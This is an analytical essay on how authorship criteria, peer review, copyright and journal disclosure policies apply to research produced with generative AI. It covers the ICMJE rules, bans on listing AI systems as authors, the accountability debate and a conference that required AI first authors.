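# Authorship, peer review and intellectual property for work made with AI: do the rules need revision?

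## What authorship, peer review and copyright are meant to do

Authorship conventions determine whose names appear on a work. In peer review, outside experts assess a scholarly manuscript before a journal decides whether to publish it. Copyright is a legal right to control who copies a text, picture, piece of music or computer program. Scholars, publishers and lawmakers developed all three on the assumption that people do the work, take the credit and answer for the mistakes.

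Generative AI, software that produces text, images, code, music or proofs in response to instructions, has put that assumption in doubt. Most of the tools that write text are large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge quantities of writing how to continue a passage. Some researchers use them only to tidy their grammar, while others hand over the analysis, the drafting or nearly the whole job. Deciding which existing rules still work under these conditions requires knowing what each rule was for.

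### Credit, accountability and control over copying

People often merge three separate things when they talk about "whose work it is". Credit is public recognition that someone made or discovered something. Accountability is the duty to explain a work, correct it and bear the consequences if it is wrong or dishonest. Control over copying is a property right. The University of California's copyright guide lists the rights US law reserves to the owner, including the rights to copy the work, distribute it, perform or display it in public, and make derivative works such as translations.

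Copyright owners can sell their rights, give them away or leave them in a will. Credit and accountability cannot be transferred in this way. A biologist who signs the copyright in an article over to a publisher is still its author and still has to explain the data if someone questions it. Credit can also be at stake when copyright is not. Someone who restates a colleague's theory in new words, without acknowledgement, takes the colleague's credit. Universities treat this as plagiarism, but it probably infringes no copyright, because copyright does not cover ideas.

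So AI can disrupt one function of authorship without disrupting another. A scientist may fully understand and stand behind an analysis that a machine devised. The scientist can then be held accountable for the analysis, but giving them credit for devising it seems awkward.

### Who counts as an author

The best-known definition of a scientific author comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow. Under ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author is someone who has done all four of these things:

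1. contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data;
2. drafted the text, or reviewed it critically for its intellectual content;
3. approved the version for publication;
4. agreed to be accountable for every aspect of the work, which includes seeing that any question about its accuracy or integrity gets a proper investigation and an answer.

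The first two criteria mostly concern credit and the last two accountability, and the committee requires all four so that nobody has credit without accountability or the reverse. People who meet fewer than four belong in the acknowledgements. Raising money, general supervision of the group, language editing or proofreading alone does not make someone an author. ICMJE also says that everyone who meets the first criterion should get the chance to meet the rest. Otherwise, a senior researcher could exclude the colleague who ran the experiments by never showing them the draft.

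ICMJE has authors, rather than editors, decide who qualifies for authorship, ideally while they are still planning the study. It refers unresolved disputes to the university or hospital where the work took place. This system relies heavily on the authors' word. In January, ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations. The committee does not allow chatbots to be listed as authors, for reasons that the next section examines.

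These criteria come from medicine, and other disciplines have their own customs. According to Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026), whose paper *greCAPTCHA* proposes examining researchers on their own manuscripts, most definitions require an author to supply accountable human judgment as well as written content.

A list of names does not show who did what, so many journals also print a contribution statement, usually using the Contributor Role Taxonomy, or CRediT. NISO's *Contributor Role Taxonomy (CRediT)* describes it as a complement to traditional authorship. It became an American national standard in 2022. Its fourteen roles are conceptualization, methodology, software, validation, formal analysis, investigation, resources, data curation, writing (original draft), writing (review and editing), visualization, supervision, project administration and funding acquisition. Each role is briefly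 defined. Formal analysis, for instance, means applying statistical, mathematical or computational techniques to study data, and validation means verifying that results can be reproduced.

CRediT and the ICMJE criteria serve different purposes and overlap only partly. A person who only secured the grant has a CRediT role but is not an ICMJE author. NISO's *CRediT role descriptors* states that the taxonomy is not a test of authorship, while ICMJE observes that contribution statements leave open how much someone must contribute, and how well, to qualify as an author. None of the fourteen CRediT definitions distinguishes a task that a person carried out from one that a person delegated to a machine, a gap that hardly mattered until recently.

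### From submission to publication

Journals differ in the details, but *Understanding the publication process*, a guide from the non-profit scientific publisher PLOS, describes the usual sequence. A technical editor first checks that the submission is complete, looking for problems such as blurry figures or a missing ethics statement. An editor who knows the subject then judges whether the paper fits the journal and could plausibly meet its standards. If not, the editor rejects it without sending it to reviewers, which is called a desk rejection.

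Papers that pass the initial screening go to outside experts. Editors at the Nature Portfolio journals typically choose two or three, according to *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions*, and more for complex interdisciplinary work. PLOS gives its reviewers about two weeks. The editor weighs the reports and makes a decision. If the editor invites a revision, the authors submit a new version, which the same editor checks against the reviewers' comments, sometimes asking the reviewers to look again. Acceptance in principle is followed by a last technical check, then formal acceptance and production.

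Reviewers advise the editor, who makes the decision. ICMJE's *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process* states that a journal need not send a paper out for review or follow the reviewers' recommendations, whether they are for or against publication. An editor can still reject a paper after accepting it if doubts about its integrity come up. After publication, readers may write in with criticisms, and authors have a duty to respond. ICMJE wants investigators to keep their data for at least ten years for reasons like this.

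The committee concedes that people widely debate the value of peer review, but credits it with giving manuscripts a fair hearing, helping editors choose among them and often improving how authors report their work. None of this certifies that the results are true. Some journals ask an independent statistician to analyse the data from a clinical trial, but reviewers were usually not in the laboratory and do not rerun the study, so they have to infer what happened from the manuscript and its supplements.

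### What copyright protects

In the United States, copyright covers "original works of authorship" fixed in a tangible form, such as a page or a computer file (*Subject matter of copyright*, 17 U.S.C. §102). The same section excludes any idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle or discovery, so copyright protects the expression of an idea but not the idea itself. TRIPS, the intellectual property treaty that binds members of the World Trade Organization, has an equivalent clause, which is reproduced in *Copyright Works*, a commentary from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body.

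A dispute about telephone directories shows how far the distinction extends. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, refused to license its listings to Feist, which published directories for larger areas. Feist took them anyway. Its 1983 directory had 46,878 listings, of which 1,309 were identical to Rural's. Four of those were fictitious entries that Rural had planted to catch copiers. The copying was clear, and two lower courts ruled for Rural.

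In *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Feist, holding that a work is original if its author created it independently and with at least a minimal degree of creativity. The work need not be novel, so two poets who independently write the same poem each hold a copyright. Facts are not original, however much work it took to collect them, because the person who first reports a fact has discovered it, not created it. A compiler can own a creative selection or arrangement of facts, but listing telephone subscribers in alphabetical order is not creative enough to qualify.

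The Supreme Court rejected the reasoning of lower courts that had sometimes protected compilations as a reward for the "sweat of the brow". It held that the main aim of copyright is to promote the progress of knowledge, which is why others may build freely on an author's ideas. Anyone may therefore reuse a research paper's findings and method under copyright law, but not its sentences. Scholarly norms of citation, rather than copyright, secure the credit for a discovery. Patent law is separate and protects new inventions and processes.

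The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright in General* explains that copyright exists from the moment the author creates and fixes the work, and that registration is generally voluntary, although the owner of a US work must register before suing an infringer. The Court in *Feist* repeated an 1884 definition of an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin". Whether an AI system's output has an originator in that sense falls under the human authorship requirement, the rule that copyright protects only expression that a person created.

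### Text as evidence of work

Copyright law, then, gives no weight to effort as such. Editors and reviewers do care about it, and until recently they could to some extent infer it from the writing. A clear, well-organised paper on a difficult subject took a long time to write, and someone who did not understand the subject would probably have failed. In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) calls the traditional paper "proof of work" because reviewers took clear prose as a sign of clear thought, and thorough description as a sign of thorough method. This guide was imperfect but easy to use, and it went largely unnoticed because nobody needed to defend it. Anyone can now use AI to produce competent academic prose of any length on demand.

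Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026), in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling*, describe what is lost when people can obtain a text without writing it. One loss is evidence about the producer, because readers can learn something from a text when it is harder to produce for people who lack the relevant knowledge or commitment, and AI makes that difference smaller. Writing also develops the writer, since composing and revising an argument is a way of thinking it through. Sometimes the making is part of what the thing is, as with an autograph, which loses its point if a machine signed it. A doctoral thesis arguably serves all three purposes, so a university that replaced it with an oral examination would recover good evidence of understanding but lose some of the other benefits.

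Once a machine could have written a fluent manuscript, fluency shows less about every manuscript, even if no one has actually used AI. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) adds that an unfinished-looking draft used to hint at how much effort had gone into the research, and that such hints disappear when every submission looks equally professional.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) give quantitative evidence for this in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They collected 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post online before formal publication, and used a statistical detector to estimate which abstracts an LLM had helped write. They measured the complexity of the language by sentence length and syllables per word. For papers posted since 2023, they checked whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published each one by June 2024. More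 complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of LLM use, but with a worse chance among LLM-assisted papers. They found the same pattern in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine learning conference.

The study has limits. The detector reads only abstracts and misses text that authors have edited heavily, publication is a rough stand-in for quality, and the models are several generations old. Some reviewers may also have disliked prose that sounded like a chatbot, in which case the reversal partly reflects their taste. I think the first half of the finding, that polish used to track merit but no longer does in AI-assisted papers, is more reliable.

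A reversal of this kind concerns how well polish signals quality, and it does not show that researchers who use AI do worse research. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) analysed 69,209 health informatics articles and found that LLM-assisted writing was not simply a marker of weaker or less serious scholarship. Those articles were indexed in PubMed, so most had presumably been accepted by an editor, and the sample cannot show much about the papers journals reject. Judging work by its polish was also unfair. Kusumegi and colleagues point out that native English speakers have long had a substantial advantage in scientific communication. A reviewer who took fluency for understanding was therefore partly rewarding researchers for their native language.

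Authors still sign a declaration that they take responsibility for their paper. Payan and colleagues observe that the signature shows an author has accepted this duty, but not that the author understands the work well enough to carry it out. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour expect some journals to give up on checking how a paper was produced and judge only the finished product, because such checks take a lot of work and still leave doubt. That might be no loss to a reader who only wants a correct result, but it would be a considerable loss to anyone who relies on publications to decide whom to hire or trust.

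### Three cases

There are many kinds of work between a text written without any AI and one that a person simply ordered from a machine. In *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, Las Vergnas (2026) mentions documentary research, discussion of arguments, data analysis and spelling correction, among others, and objects that a single figure for the percentage "written by AI" hides these differences. Three invented cases show the range.

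In the edited paper, researchers design and carry out a study, analyse the results and write a full draft. A generative AI tool then polishes the language without changing the argument or findings.

In the joint paper, the researchers choose the question and gather the data. An AI system designs the analysis and drafts the text. The researchers then check the analysis, revise the draft and submit it under their own names.

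In the generated paper, one person gives an AI system a single instruction to write a paper on some topic. The system produces everything, from the research question to the reference list, and the person submits the result unchanged.

The edited paper and the joint paper are AI-assisted work, to which both a person and an AI system contributed. The generated paper is AI-generated work, with no human contribution beyond a general instruction. All three might be equally well written when they reach an editor. Later sections test each rule on these papers and, where relevant, on similar cases in art, music and invention.

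## Deciding who may be named as an author

Authors settle whose names go on a manuscript before it reaches a journal, as ICMJE intends. Editors can still ask for a contribution statement. If the authors want to add or drop a name after submission, the editor should ask for an explanation and a signed agreement from everyone on the list and from the person joining or leaving it. ICMJE also wants editors to ask questions when a study uses data from a poorer country but lists no author from there, because research groups sometimes leave out their local colleagues.

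### Applying the criteria

An editor checking an author list would consider each person separately. A researcher who ran the experiments, revised the draft, approved the final version and agreed to answer for it is an author, but a head of department who only raised the money is not. A statistician who analysed the data but never saw the draft does not qualify yet, though her colleagues should give her the chance to revise and approve it. Accountability is the hardest criterion to judge from outside. ICMJE expects every author to know which co-authors are responsible for which parts and to have confidence in their integrity, but an editor usually sees only a signed form.

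In *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023), Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues applied the same criteria to LLMs and concluded that a model can arguably meet two of them, by contributing to the design or analysis and by drafting the text. A user can also get a chatbot to output a statement of approval, but nobody could hold the chatbot to it, and it cannot be accountable for mistakes. AI systems now contribute far more than they did in 2023. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, describe systems that form hypotheses, run experiments, analyse the results and write the paper. These systems are still little closer to meeting the criteria for approval and accountability.

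ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, from the January 2026 revision, states that chatbots and similar AI tools "should not be listed as authors" because a tool cannot take responsibility for whether the work is accurate, honest and original. People are therefore responsible for everything they submit, including the parts a machine produced. Authors may not cite an AI system as the author of a source either, a practice that ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* also forbids. Editors can enforce the rule against listing AI tools as authors by reading the title page, but they cannot enforce the criteria for people that way.

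### How the ban came about

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By late January the journalist Chris Stokel-Walker, in *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers*, had found at least four papers and preprints that credited a chatbot as an author. One was a preprint on medical education with ChatGPT among its 12 authors. Another was an editorial in a nursing journal, whose editor-in-chief said he had missed the credit and would correct it. Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs the drug-discovery company Insilico Medicine, had listed ChatGPT ahead of himself on an article in *Oncoscience*. The oldest of the four credited GPT-3, an earlier model, with two human co-authors. One journal had rejected it after review, and a second had accepted it with GPT-3 still listed as an author.

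Publishers reacted within days. On 26 January 2023 Nature announced that it would not credit any LLM as an author, because AI tools cannot take on the accountability that authorship carries. Science (2023) followed a day later with a stricter policy. Its editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, barred AI authors and, at that time, any AI-generated text or figures, and classed violations as scientific misconduct. ICMJE's current rules are milder and allow AI-generated text if the authors disclose and check it.

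The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on research integrity, published its position on 13 February 2023. COPE (2023) added a legal reason to the moral one: AI tools are not legal entities, so they cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licence agreements. ICMJE added the exclusion to its own recommendations later that year. The rule also spread beyond medicine, and the American Mathematical Society adopted COPE's statement (AMS, *Use of Artificial Intelligence*).

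*Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT* (2023), a guest post in The Scholarly Kitchen, called the publishers' response a knee-jerk reaction to a handful of cases, some of which looked like stunts to test the limits of authorship. The criticism has some merit. Richard Sever, co-founder of the preprint server that hosted the medical education paper, told Stokel-Walker that people had listed pets and fictional characters as authors before. Banning AI authors was easy for publishers because hardly anyone wanted to list one, and the ban did not address the far more common papers in which AI did much of the work but only people are named as authors.

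The ban on AI authorship has nevertheless lasted. In *Generative AI in Publishing*, Yan, Glickman and colleagues (2026) report on an August panel of current and former editors of statistical and medical journals. The panellists disagreed about how much AI use authors should disclose and whether AI should supply research ideas, but none wanted AI systems named as authors.

### The accountability argument

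Nearly all of these policies rest on the same argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. An author has to approve the work for publication. Approval is a kind of consent, and it means something only if it comes from someone who could have refused for reasons of their own.
2. An author has to answer for the work afterwards, for instance by explaining the method to a reader who cannot reproduce the result or by responding to an accusation of fraud.
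3. An author has to correct the work if it is wrong, and bear the consequences if it is dishonest.
4. An AI system can do none of these things in the sense required.
5. So an AI system cannot be an author, and the people who used it must answer for its share.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which Resnik and colleagues defend by distinguishing causal from moral responsibility. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop causes the damage but is not morally responsible for it, because a child of that age cannot yet act on moral principles. The parent who should have been watching is morally responsible. Resnik and colleagues compare AI research agents to the child because such agents cause things to happen but neither understand moral duties nor have any inner motive to fulfil them.

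This is a strong claim about the nature of AI, and they concede that it is controversial among philosophers. A journal may not need to rely on it. A chatbot can already produce an explanation, possibly a good one, of how it carried out an analysis. But a university cannot discipline a chatbot, and a chatbot has no career for a retraction to damage. Resnik and colleagues point out that updates keep changing these systems, so it becomes unclear when two versions count as the same one. A reader who raises a doubt five years after publication could find that the model on the title page no longer exists. These practical obstacles would remain even if philosophers proved that some models have moral understanding.

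*Editors' statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies*, published by bioethics editors in 2023, defends the ban but acknowledges that its argument may seem to settle the matter by "sheer stipulation", since it simply reserves authorship for members of the moral community. Michel Foucault's account of authorship, which *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship* took up in November 2026, gives the ban some historical support. In his account, texts acquired real named authors once authorities could punish somebody for writing them, so naming the person who will answer for a text is one of the oldest purposes of authorship.

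### Human authors who fail the test

If accountability is the reason for barring AI from authorship, the same rule should apply to people, and many human authors do not meet the ICMJE criteria. Honorary authors, such as a laboratory head whose name goes on every paper, have contributed too little. A researcher who dies before the final draft can neither approve it nor answer for it, yet journals commonly print the name with a note. Large consortia list hundreds of authors on a paper that none of them fully understands.

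Dead co-authors challenge the ban more than honorary authors do. Honorary authorship breaks the rules, and Resnik and colleagues observe that the difficulty of catching it never made it acceptable. A dead co-author is a real but narrow exception. Unlike an AI system, that person was once able to take responsibility, and surviving colleagues can answer for what remains.

Research consortia are a harder case for the accountability requirement, and the philosopher Neil Levy (2024) bases his argument on them in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*. In a trial spread over many hospitals, someone may supply indispensable expertise at one site and be unable to comment usefully on anything else. Often not even the lead author can vouch for every part. Levy concludes that journals have three options. They could drop the accountability requirement, in which case some AI systems already qualify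 as authors. They could enforce it strictly and strip authorship from a great many scientists. Or they could require each author to be accountable only for their own contribution. Levy considers this last option the least disruptive, and he accepts that it would still exclude AI.

So Levy's objection is stronger against the wording of the accountability criterion than against the ban. Others have moved towards the same local reading. The Ethics Blog, from Uppsala University, discusses a reply to Levy by Gert Helgesson and William Bülow. It explains the criterion as requiring authors to answer for the part they are competent to judge and to make sure someone looks into any problem they suspect elsewhere in the study. *Creating a responsible authorship culture in science*, a set of recommendations from March 2026, adds that at least some authors must make sure that questions about any part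 of the work get an answer.

Levy considers a looser reading of the ICMJE text, on which an author need only be able to get questions about the work investigated. He rejects it as too undemanding because a research coordinator with no part in the study could satisfy it. But an author must meet all four ICMJE criteria, and the coordinator would still fail the contribution criterion, so the looser reading seems workable.

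Local accountability leaves a gap when AI does part of the work. In an all-human consortium, the statistician answers for the statistics. If an AI system did the statistics, nobody is responsible for them by default, so someone on the team has to agree to be. That person must be competent enough to judge work they did not do.

### When contribution and responsibility come apart

ICMJE's criteria are based on the assumption that whoever does the intellectual work can also answer for it. When an AI system does most of the work, it cannot qualify as an author because it cannot take responsibility, and the person who does take responsibility may have contributed too little to qualify. The paper may then have no eligible author. Some critics of the ban on AI authorship therefore propose naming the AI system as the author and thanking the person in the acknowledgements.

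Resnik and colleagues would rather change how research is done than who is named as an author. They want people to be substantially involved from the start. If that did not happen, someone could still audit the data, reproduce an experiment or propose another interpretation. Resnik and colleagues admit that this is second best. It is also awkward, because it asks researchers to add work partly to qualify as authors. An audit is worth doing for its own sake, but a token reinterpretation probably is not.

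Udo Schuklenk (2026), in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship*, thinks the authorless paper is a pseudo-problem. Schuklenk, who has edited the journal *Bioethics* for a quarter of a century, argues that a journal needs a guarantor, an identifiable person who warrants that the claims are accurate and the sources genuine, and who accepts professional penalties if they are not. Anyone who has reviewed, checked and approved an AI-drafted manuscript can give that warrant. Hiring committees and funders would then decide who deserves credit. This makes the editors' job simpler, but it leaves the harder question to people who have even less information about how the work was produced, as hiring committees mostly read the author list.

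Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that credit is harder to deserve than blame. On traditional theories, people can deserve blame for harm they never intended if they were reckless or negligent, but they deserve credit only if they contributed some effort, talent or sacrifice. For example, a researcher who pastes an AI-written literature review into a paper without reading it closely is fully to blame if it contains a fabricated reference, but deserves very little praise if it is brilliant. They call this the credit-blame asymmetry and expect it to produce "achievement gaps", in which good work gets done and no human can claim it as an achievement.

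One objection is that it seems too harsh to hold a senior scientist fully responsible for a machine's misconduct, since universities do not usually hold one fully responsible for a student's. Resnik and colleagues take this objection seriously but answer that a machine, unlike a student, cannot take the blame, so excusing the scientist would leave nobody responsible. They also note that US federal rules already allow a finding of research misconduct for reckless behaviour, and they would consider it reckless to use AI to conduct research without reviewing the output.

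Another reply is that the asymmetry gives people too little credit. *Owning what one did not make*, an October 2026 analysis of co-creation with AI, counts direction, selection, editing and control over release as grounds for authorship, alongside the labour of producing a first version. Someone who rejected nine AI-designed analyses and could explain why the tenth was right has shown skill. The asymmetry remains, but it shrinks as the person's judgment plays a larger part, and it is greatest when someone accepts whatever the machine produces.

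Laypeople seem to share some of these intuitions. Earp, Porsdam Mann and Liu, with colleagues, asked laypeople in several countries, including the United Kingdom, China and Singapore, to judge people who had produced something beneficial or harmful using a standard LLM, an LLM personalised to the user, or no AI. Participants generally gave more credit to users of personalised models than to users of standard ones. The type of model made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception in China. British participants blamed people more for harmful output if they had used either type of LLM. The experiment measures what people think others deserve, not what they do deserve, but it is useful evidence of how admitting to AI use may affect a person's reputation.

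An author list cannot separate credit from blame, because it attaches the same name to both. Replacing the list with contribution statements would be a much larger reform. A researcher who expects full blame but reduced credit for work made with AI has a reason to check the AI's output carefully, but also a reason not to disclose using AI.

### A conference that required AI first authors

A group based mainly at Stanford University tried the opposite rule, requiring an AI system as first author of each paper submitted to its conference. The system had to have contributed substantially to the planning, execution and writing, and people could be co-authors. On the conference website, Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025), the organisers argued that banning AI authors encourages researchers to hide or minimise AI's contribution, which makes it harder to learn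 how AI is changing research.

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes a conference that received 315 submissions. The organisers desk-rejected 62 that were incomplete, and three LLM reviewers scored the other 253. Human experts read the 79 with the highest scores, and the programme committee accepted 48. Authors had to state how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results, and writing.

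Authors reported that AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage in about 23% of submissions but only about 15% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better papers involved more human guidance. The evidence for that is weak because 15% of the 48 accepted papers is only about seven, the submitting authors estimated AI's share themselves, and LLM reviewers did the first round of selection. The difference almost disappears on a looser measure, since AI had done more than half the work at every stage in 57% of submissions and 55% of accepted papers.

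The references were a more serious problem. An automated check flagged 142 of the 253 papers, about 56%, because a web search found no match for at least one reference. Some of the flagged references may be real publications that the search missed, but several authors also complained of invented references, overstated findings and a lack of original ideas. The models are now more than a year old, so these error rates are a poor guide to current systems.

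The organisers concluded that AI agents show promise as co-scientists, that human co-authors need to check carefully for references the agents have invented, and that journals should adopt a detailed checklist of what people and AI did at each stage. But one expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) called the event "less a glimpse of the future than a satire of the present".

The experiment is a useful test of the ban mainly on the question of credit. Authors could acknowledge AI's share openly because the conference had removed the penalty for doing so, and over half reported that AI had done most of the work. But the organisers turned to the human co-authors to check references, so the humans remained accountable while the AI first author got the credit. That arrangement might suit some researchers, but a journal could get much the same openness by requiring the checklist without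 listing AI as an author.

### The three cases

Applying the ICMJE criteria to the edited, joint and generated papers gives these results:

| Who | Contributed to the research | Drafted or critically revised | Approved | Accountable | Author? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited paper: researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Edited paper: AI tool | No | No, language editing only | No | No | No |
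| Joint paper: researchers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they understand the analysis | Yes |
| Joint paper: AI system | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Generated paper: person | No | No | Yes | Agreed to it, but checked nothing | No |
| Generated paper: AI system | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Authorship is easy to decide when AI has only edited a paper. The AI should be acknowledged rather than named as an author, as a human copy-editor would be for the same work.

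The generated paper has no eligible author, so a journal that follows ICMJE should not publish it. Schuklenk's guarantor would not change this, because the person who submitted the paper has reviewed nothing and has no basis to vouch for it. The ban works well here, but it depends on that person admitting what happened, and it binds only those who publish in journals that adopt it. A company can still post a paper under a model's name, as Anthropic did in December 2026 with a mathematics paper credited to Claude.

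The joint paper is harder, although the criteria give a clear answer. The researchers chose the question, gathered the data, revised the draft and approved it, so they are authors, but the AI system is not. Earp, who worked on the asymmetry argument with Porsdam Mann, has since considered a similar case. In the conference talk *Doing ethics with AI*, Earp (2025) asked whether an LLM could play a role analogous to that of a "junior author".

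If a human statistician had designed the analysis and written the first draft of the joint paper, ICMJE's rules would have required her colleagues to offer her the chance to revise and approve it, and so to become an author. Publishing without her name would have been ghost authorship. When an AI system does the same work, the rules forbid listing it as an author, and a reader who sees only the author list will assume that the researchers devised the analysis themselves. ICMJE has researchers describe the AI's contribution in the methods section and the acknowledgements, so whether they get more credit than they earned depends on what they write there.

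## Declaring the use of AI in a manuscript

Journals do not list AI systems as authors, so readers can usually learn what an AI system contributed only from a disclosure, in which the authors state which AI tools they used, for what, and in which parts of the work. Nearly every journal with an AI policy now requires a disclosure. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* surveyed 32 journals from an orthopaedic surgeon's point of view and found that 29 had an AI policy and 28 of those required disclosure. *Artificial intelligence policies in neurology journals* found the same requirement at 96 of the 97 journals that mentioned AI.

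Journals agree much less on the details. In the orthopaedic sample, 11 journals wanted the statement in the methods section and four in a separate section, while others asked for it in the cover letter or in several places, or did not specify a location.

### Where the rules differ

The table below compares six policies. The American medical journal JAMA revised its rules in the summer of 2026. NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) notes that the revision also explains why some uses are prohibited, and RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026), written for rheumatologists, lists the new requirements. Zhang's *Updated generative AI policies for journals* (2026) lists those of the publisher Elsevier, and Yan and colleagues summarise Wiley's rule. The PLOS entry follows PLOS's *Ethical Publishing Practice* as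 it stood in May. Routledge (2026), in *Updated PLOS Medicine policies on the use of artificial intelligence*, announced a further update on 2 December. The European Journal of International Law (EJIL) adopted its first AI policy in July.

| Policy | Must authors declare language editing? | What the declaration contains | Uses the policy restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE, January 2026 | Yes, no exemption | How the authors used AI, in the cover letter and the manuscript | Citing AI output as a primary source |
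| JAMA, summer 2026 | Not grammar and spelling checks | Tool, version, maker, dates, how and where the authors used it, and that they take responsibility | Drafting opinion articles, letters and replies to reviewers; clinical images, unless part of the disclosed research method |
| PLOS, May 2026 | Yes, no exemption | Tools, how the authors used them and checked the output, and which parts AI affected | Hypotheses, interpretations and conclusions that are not the authors' own ideas; fabricated data |
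| Wiley, 2026 | Not basic spelling and grammar help, but substantial editing and translation | – | – |
| Elsevier, August 2026 | Not basic spelling, grammar and punctuation checks, but substantive changes to sentence structure | Tool, purpose, and that the authors reviewed the content and take responsibility | Primary research images; graphical abstracts from general-purpose image tools |
| EJIL, July 2026 | – | – | Papers in which the AI's intellectual contribution rivals the authors' |

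A dash marks a point on which the published account of the policy gives no detail.

When researchers use an AI tool to polish prose they wrote themselves, whether they must declare it depends on how the exemption is worded. The ICMJE and PLOS rules require a declaration. At an Elsevier journal, it depends on whether the tool restructured sentences or only corrected them, which many authors will not remember. De Gruyter Brill's *AI-Policy for Authors* exempts copy-editing as well as proofreading, so they would probably have nothing to declare there.

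Journals also disagree about prompts, the instructions a user types into the system. Yulin Hswen, an associate editor at JAMA, told the panel described by Yan and colleagues that the journal wanted authors to report the prompt as well as the model, but RheumNow's list of the revised guidance's requirements does not include prompts. The *Philippine Journal of Otolaryngology Head and Neck Surgery* asks for the full prompt behind any AI-generated research results, with the time and date of the query. Elsevier wants authors to describe the use of AI in research reproducibly. A prompt alone is not enough for this, because the same prompt can produce a different answer the next day, and the developer may have updated the model in the meantime.

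JAMA's ban on AI-drafted opinion articles and letters is unusual. According to RheumNow, editors had seen a surge of such pieces, often from people with no expertise in the topic. Readers of opinion articles want to know what an experienced person thinks, so the ban makes more sense there than it would for a methods section. RheumNow also reports that JAMA bars authors from using AI to generate or format references, but Yan and colleagues write that JAMA discourages this.

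Journals are most evenly divided over AI-generated images. Of the 97 neurology journals, 37 allowed them, 39 prohibited them and 21 did not address the question. Elsevier's rule depends on the image's purpose. Authors may use AI to help draw a flow chart or a timeline, because it only explains something, but they may not use it to create or alter a microscope photograph or a patient scan, which readers take as evidence. An image's purpose seems a better basis for a rule than whether software made it.

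EJIL's policy is the strictest of the six in one respect. *Generating the New World* (2026), Akira Kato's post on the journal's blog, EJIL: Talk!, explains that the authors' intellectual contribution must clearly outweigh the AI's. A submission fails if the AI's share would have earned a person co-authorship. That rules out the joint paper, however fully its authors declared the AI's role, because a human statistician who did the same work would have earned co-authorship.

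Kato objects that legal scholars have no settled practice for deciding when a human research assistant becomes a co-author, and that an editor who took no part in the research is badly placed to judge. Even collecting the relevant literature involves decisions about what counts as relevant. In an earlier EJIL: Talk! post, Niccolò Ridi called the policy "wisely narrow". It does at least set a limit on AI involvement, which most policies avoid doing. But it discourages honest disclosure, because authors who accurately describe a large AI contribution give the editor grounds to reject the paper, while authors who play it down may avoid rejection.

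### Choosing a threshold

Some bodies require authors to disclose any use of AI, however minor. *Update to the AJPS AI Policy for Authors* (Reiter and Berinsky, 2026) requires contributors to the American Journal of Political Science to disclose any AI tool they used in preparing the manuscript or doing the research, and to describe the specific tasks. Brazil's national research council adopted a similar rule in March for the science it supports, according to *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026). Such a rule is simple to state, but AI is now part of search engines, word processors and programming tools. A researcher who took the rule literally would list many trivial uses, and the reviewer would have to search for the one that matters.

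David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini proposed a narrower rule in *Disclosing artificial intelligence use in scientific research and publication* (2025). They would require disclosure only when AI use is both intentional and substantial. AI use is intentional if the researcher uses the tool directly for a particular purpose, which would presumably exclude a summary that a search engine displays unasked. It is substantial if the AI produces evidence, analysis or discussion that supports the study's conclusions, or directly affects the content of the research or publication. Disclosing other uses would be optional or unnecessary.

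On this test the joint paper needs a disclosure and the edited paper probably does not, which seems right. But authors have to judge for themselves what is substantial, and they may have reasons to set a high threshold. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, finds the existing criteria unclear even for wording, where many journals exempt grammar checks but not revising or editing.

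Ideas that come from AI are even harder to cover with a disclosure rule. Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot for possible explanations of an odd result, picks one, tests it and writes the paper by hand. The central idea came from the AI, but a rule about AI-generated text would not require the researcher to declare it. Resnik and Hosseini's rule probably would. At the statisticians' panel, Paul Albert, who co-edits *Statistics in Medicine*, wanted authors to separate their own contribution from the AI's whenever it gave intellectual help, such as ideas, simulation designs or proofs.

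Authors cannot always report every model and prompt they used. At the same panel in August 2026, an audience member described consulting many models in about a hundred interactions while formulating a statistical model, and could no longer reconstruct them all. Albert recommended reporting that broad pattern instead. Minge Xie, another editor, agreed that a journal needs an account of the process, not a full record of prompts. Hswen still considered detailed records essential for evaluating and reproducing the work.

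Mark Glickman, the moderator, raised a statistical problem with exploring so many models. Standard tests generally assume that the researcher chose the analysis before seeing which one gave the best result. Someone who tries a hundred suggestions and keeps the best will tend to overstate the strength of the finding, even if every calculation is correct. So readers need to know roughly how many alternatives the author considered, and this matters more than the exact wording of any one prompt.

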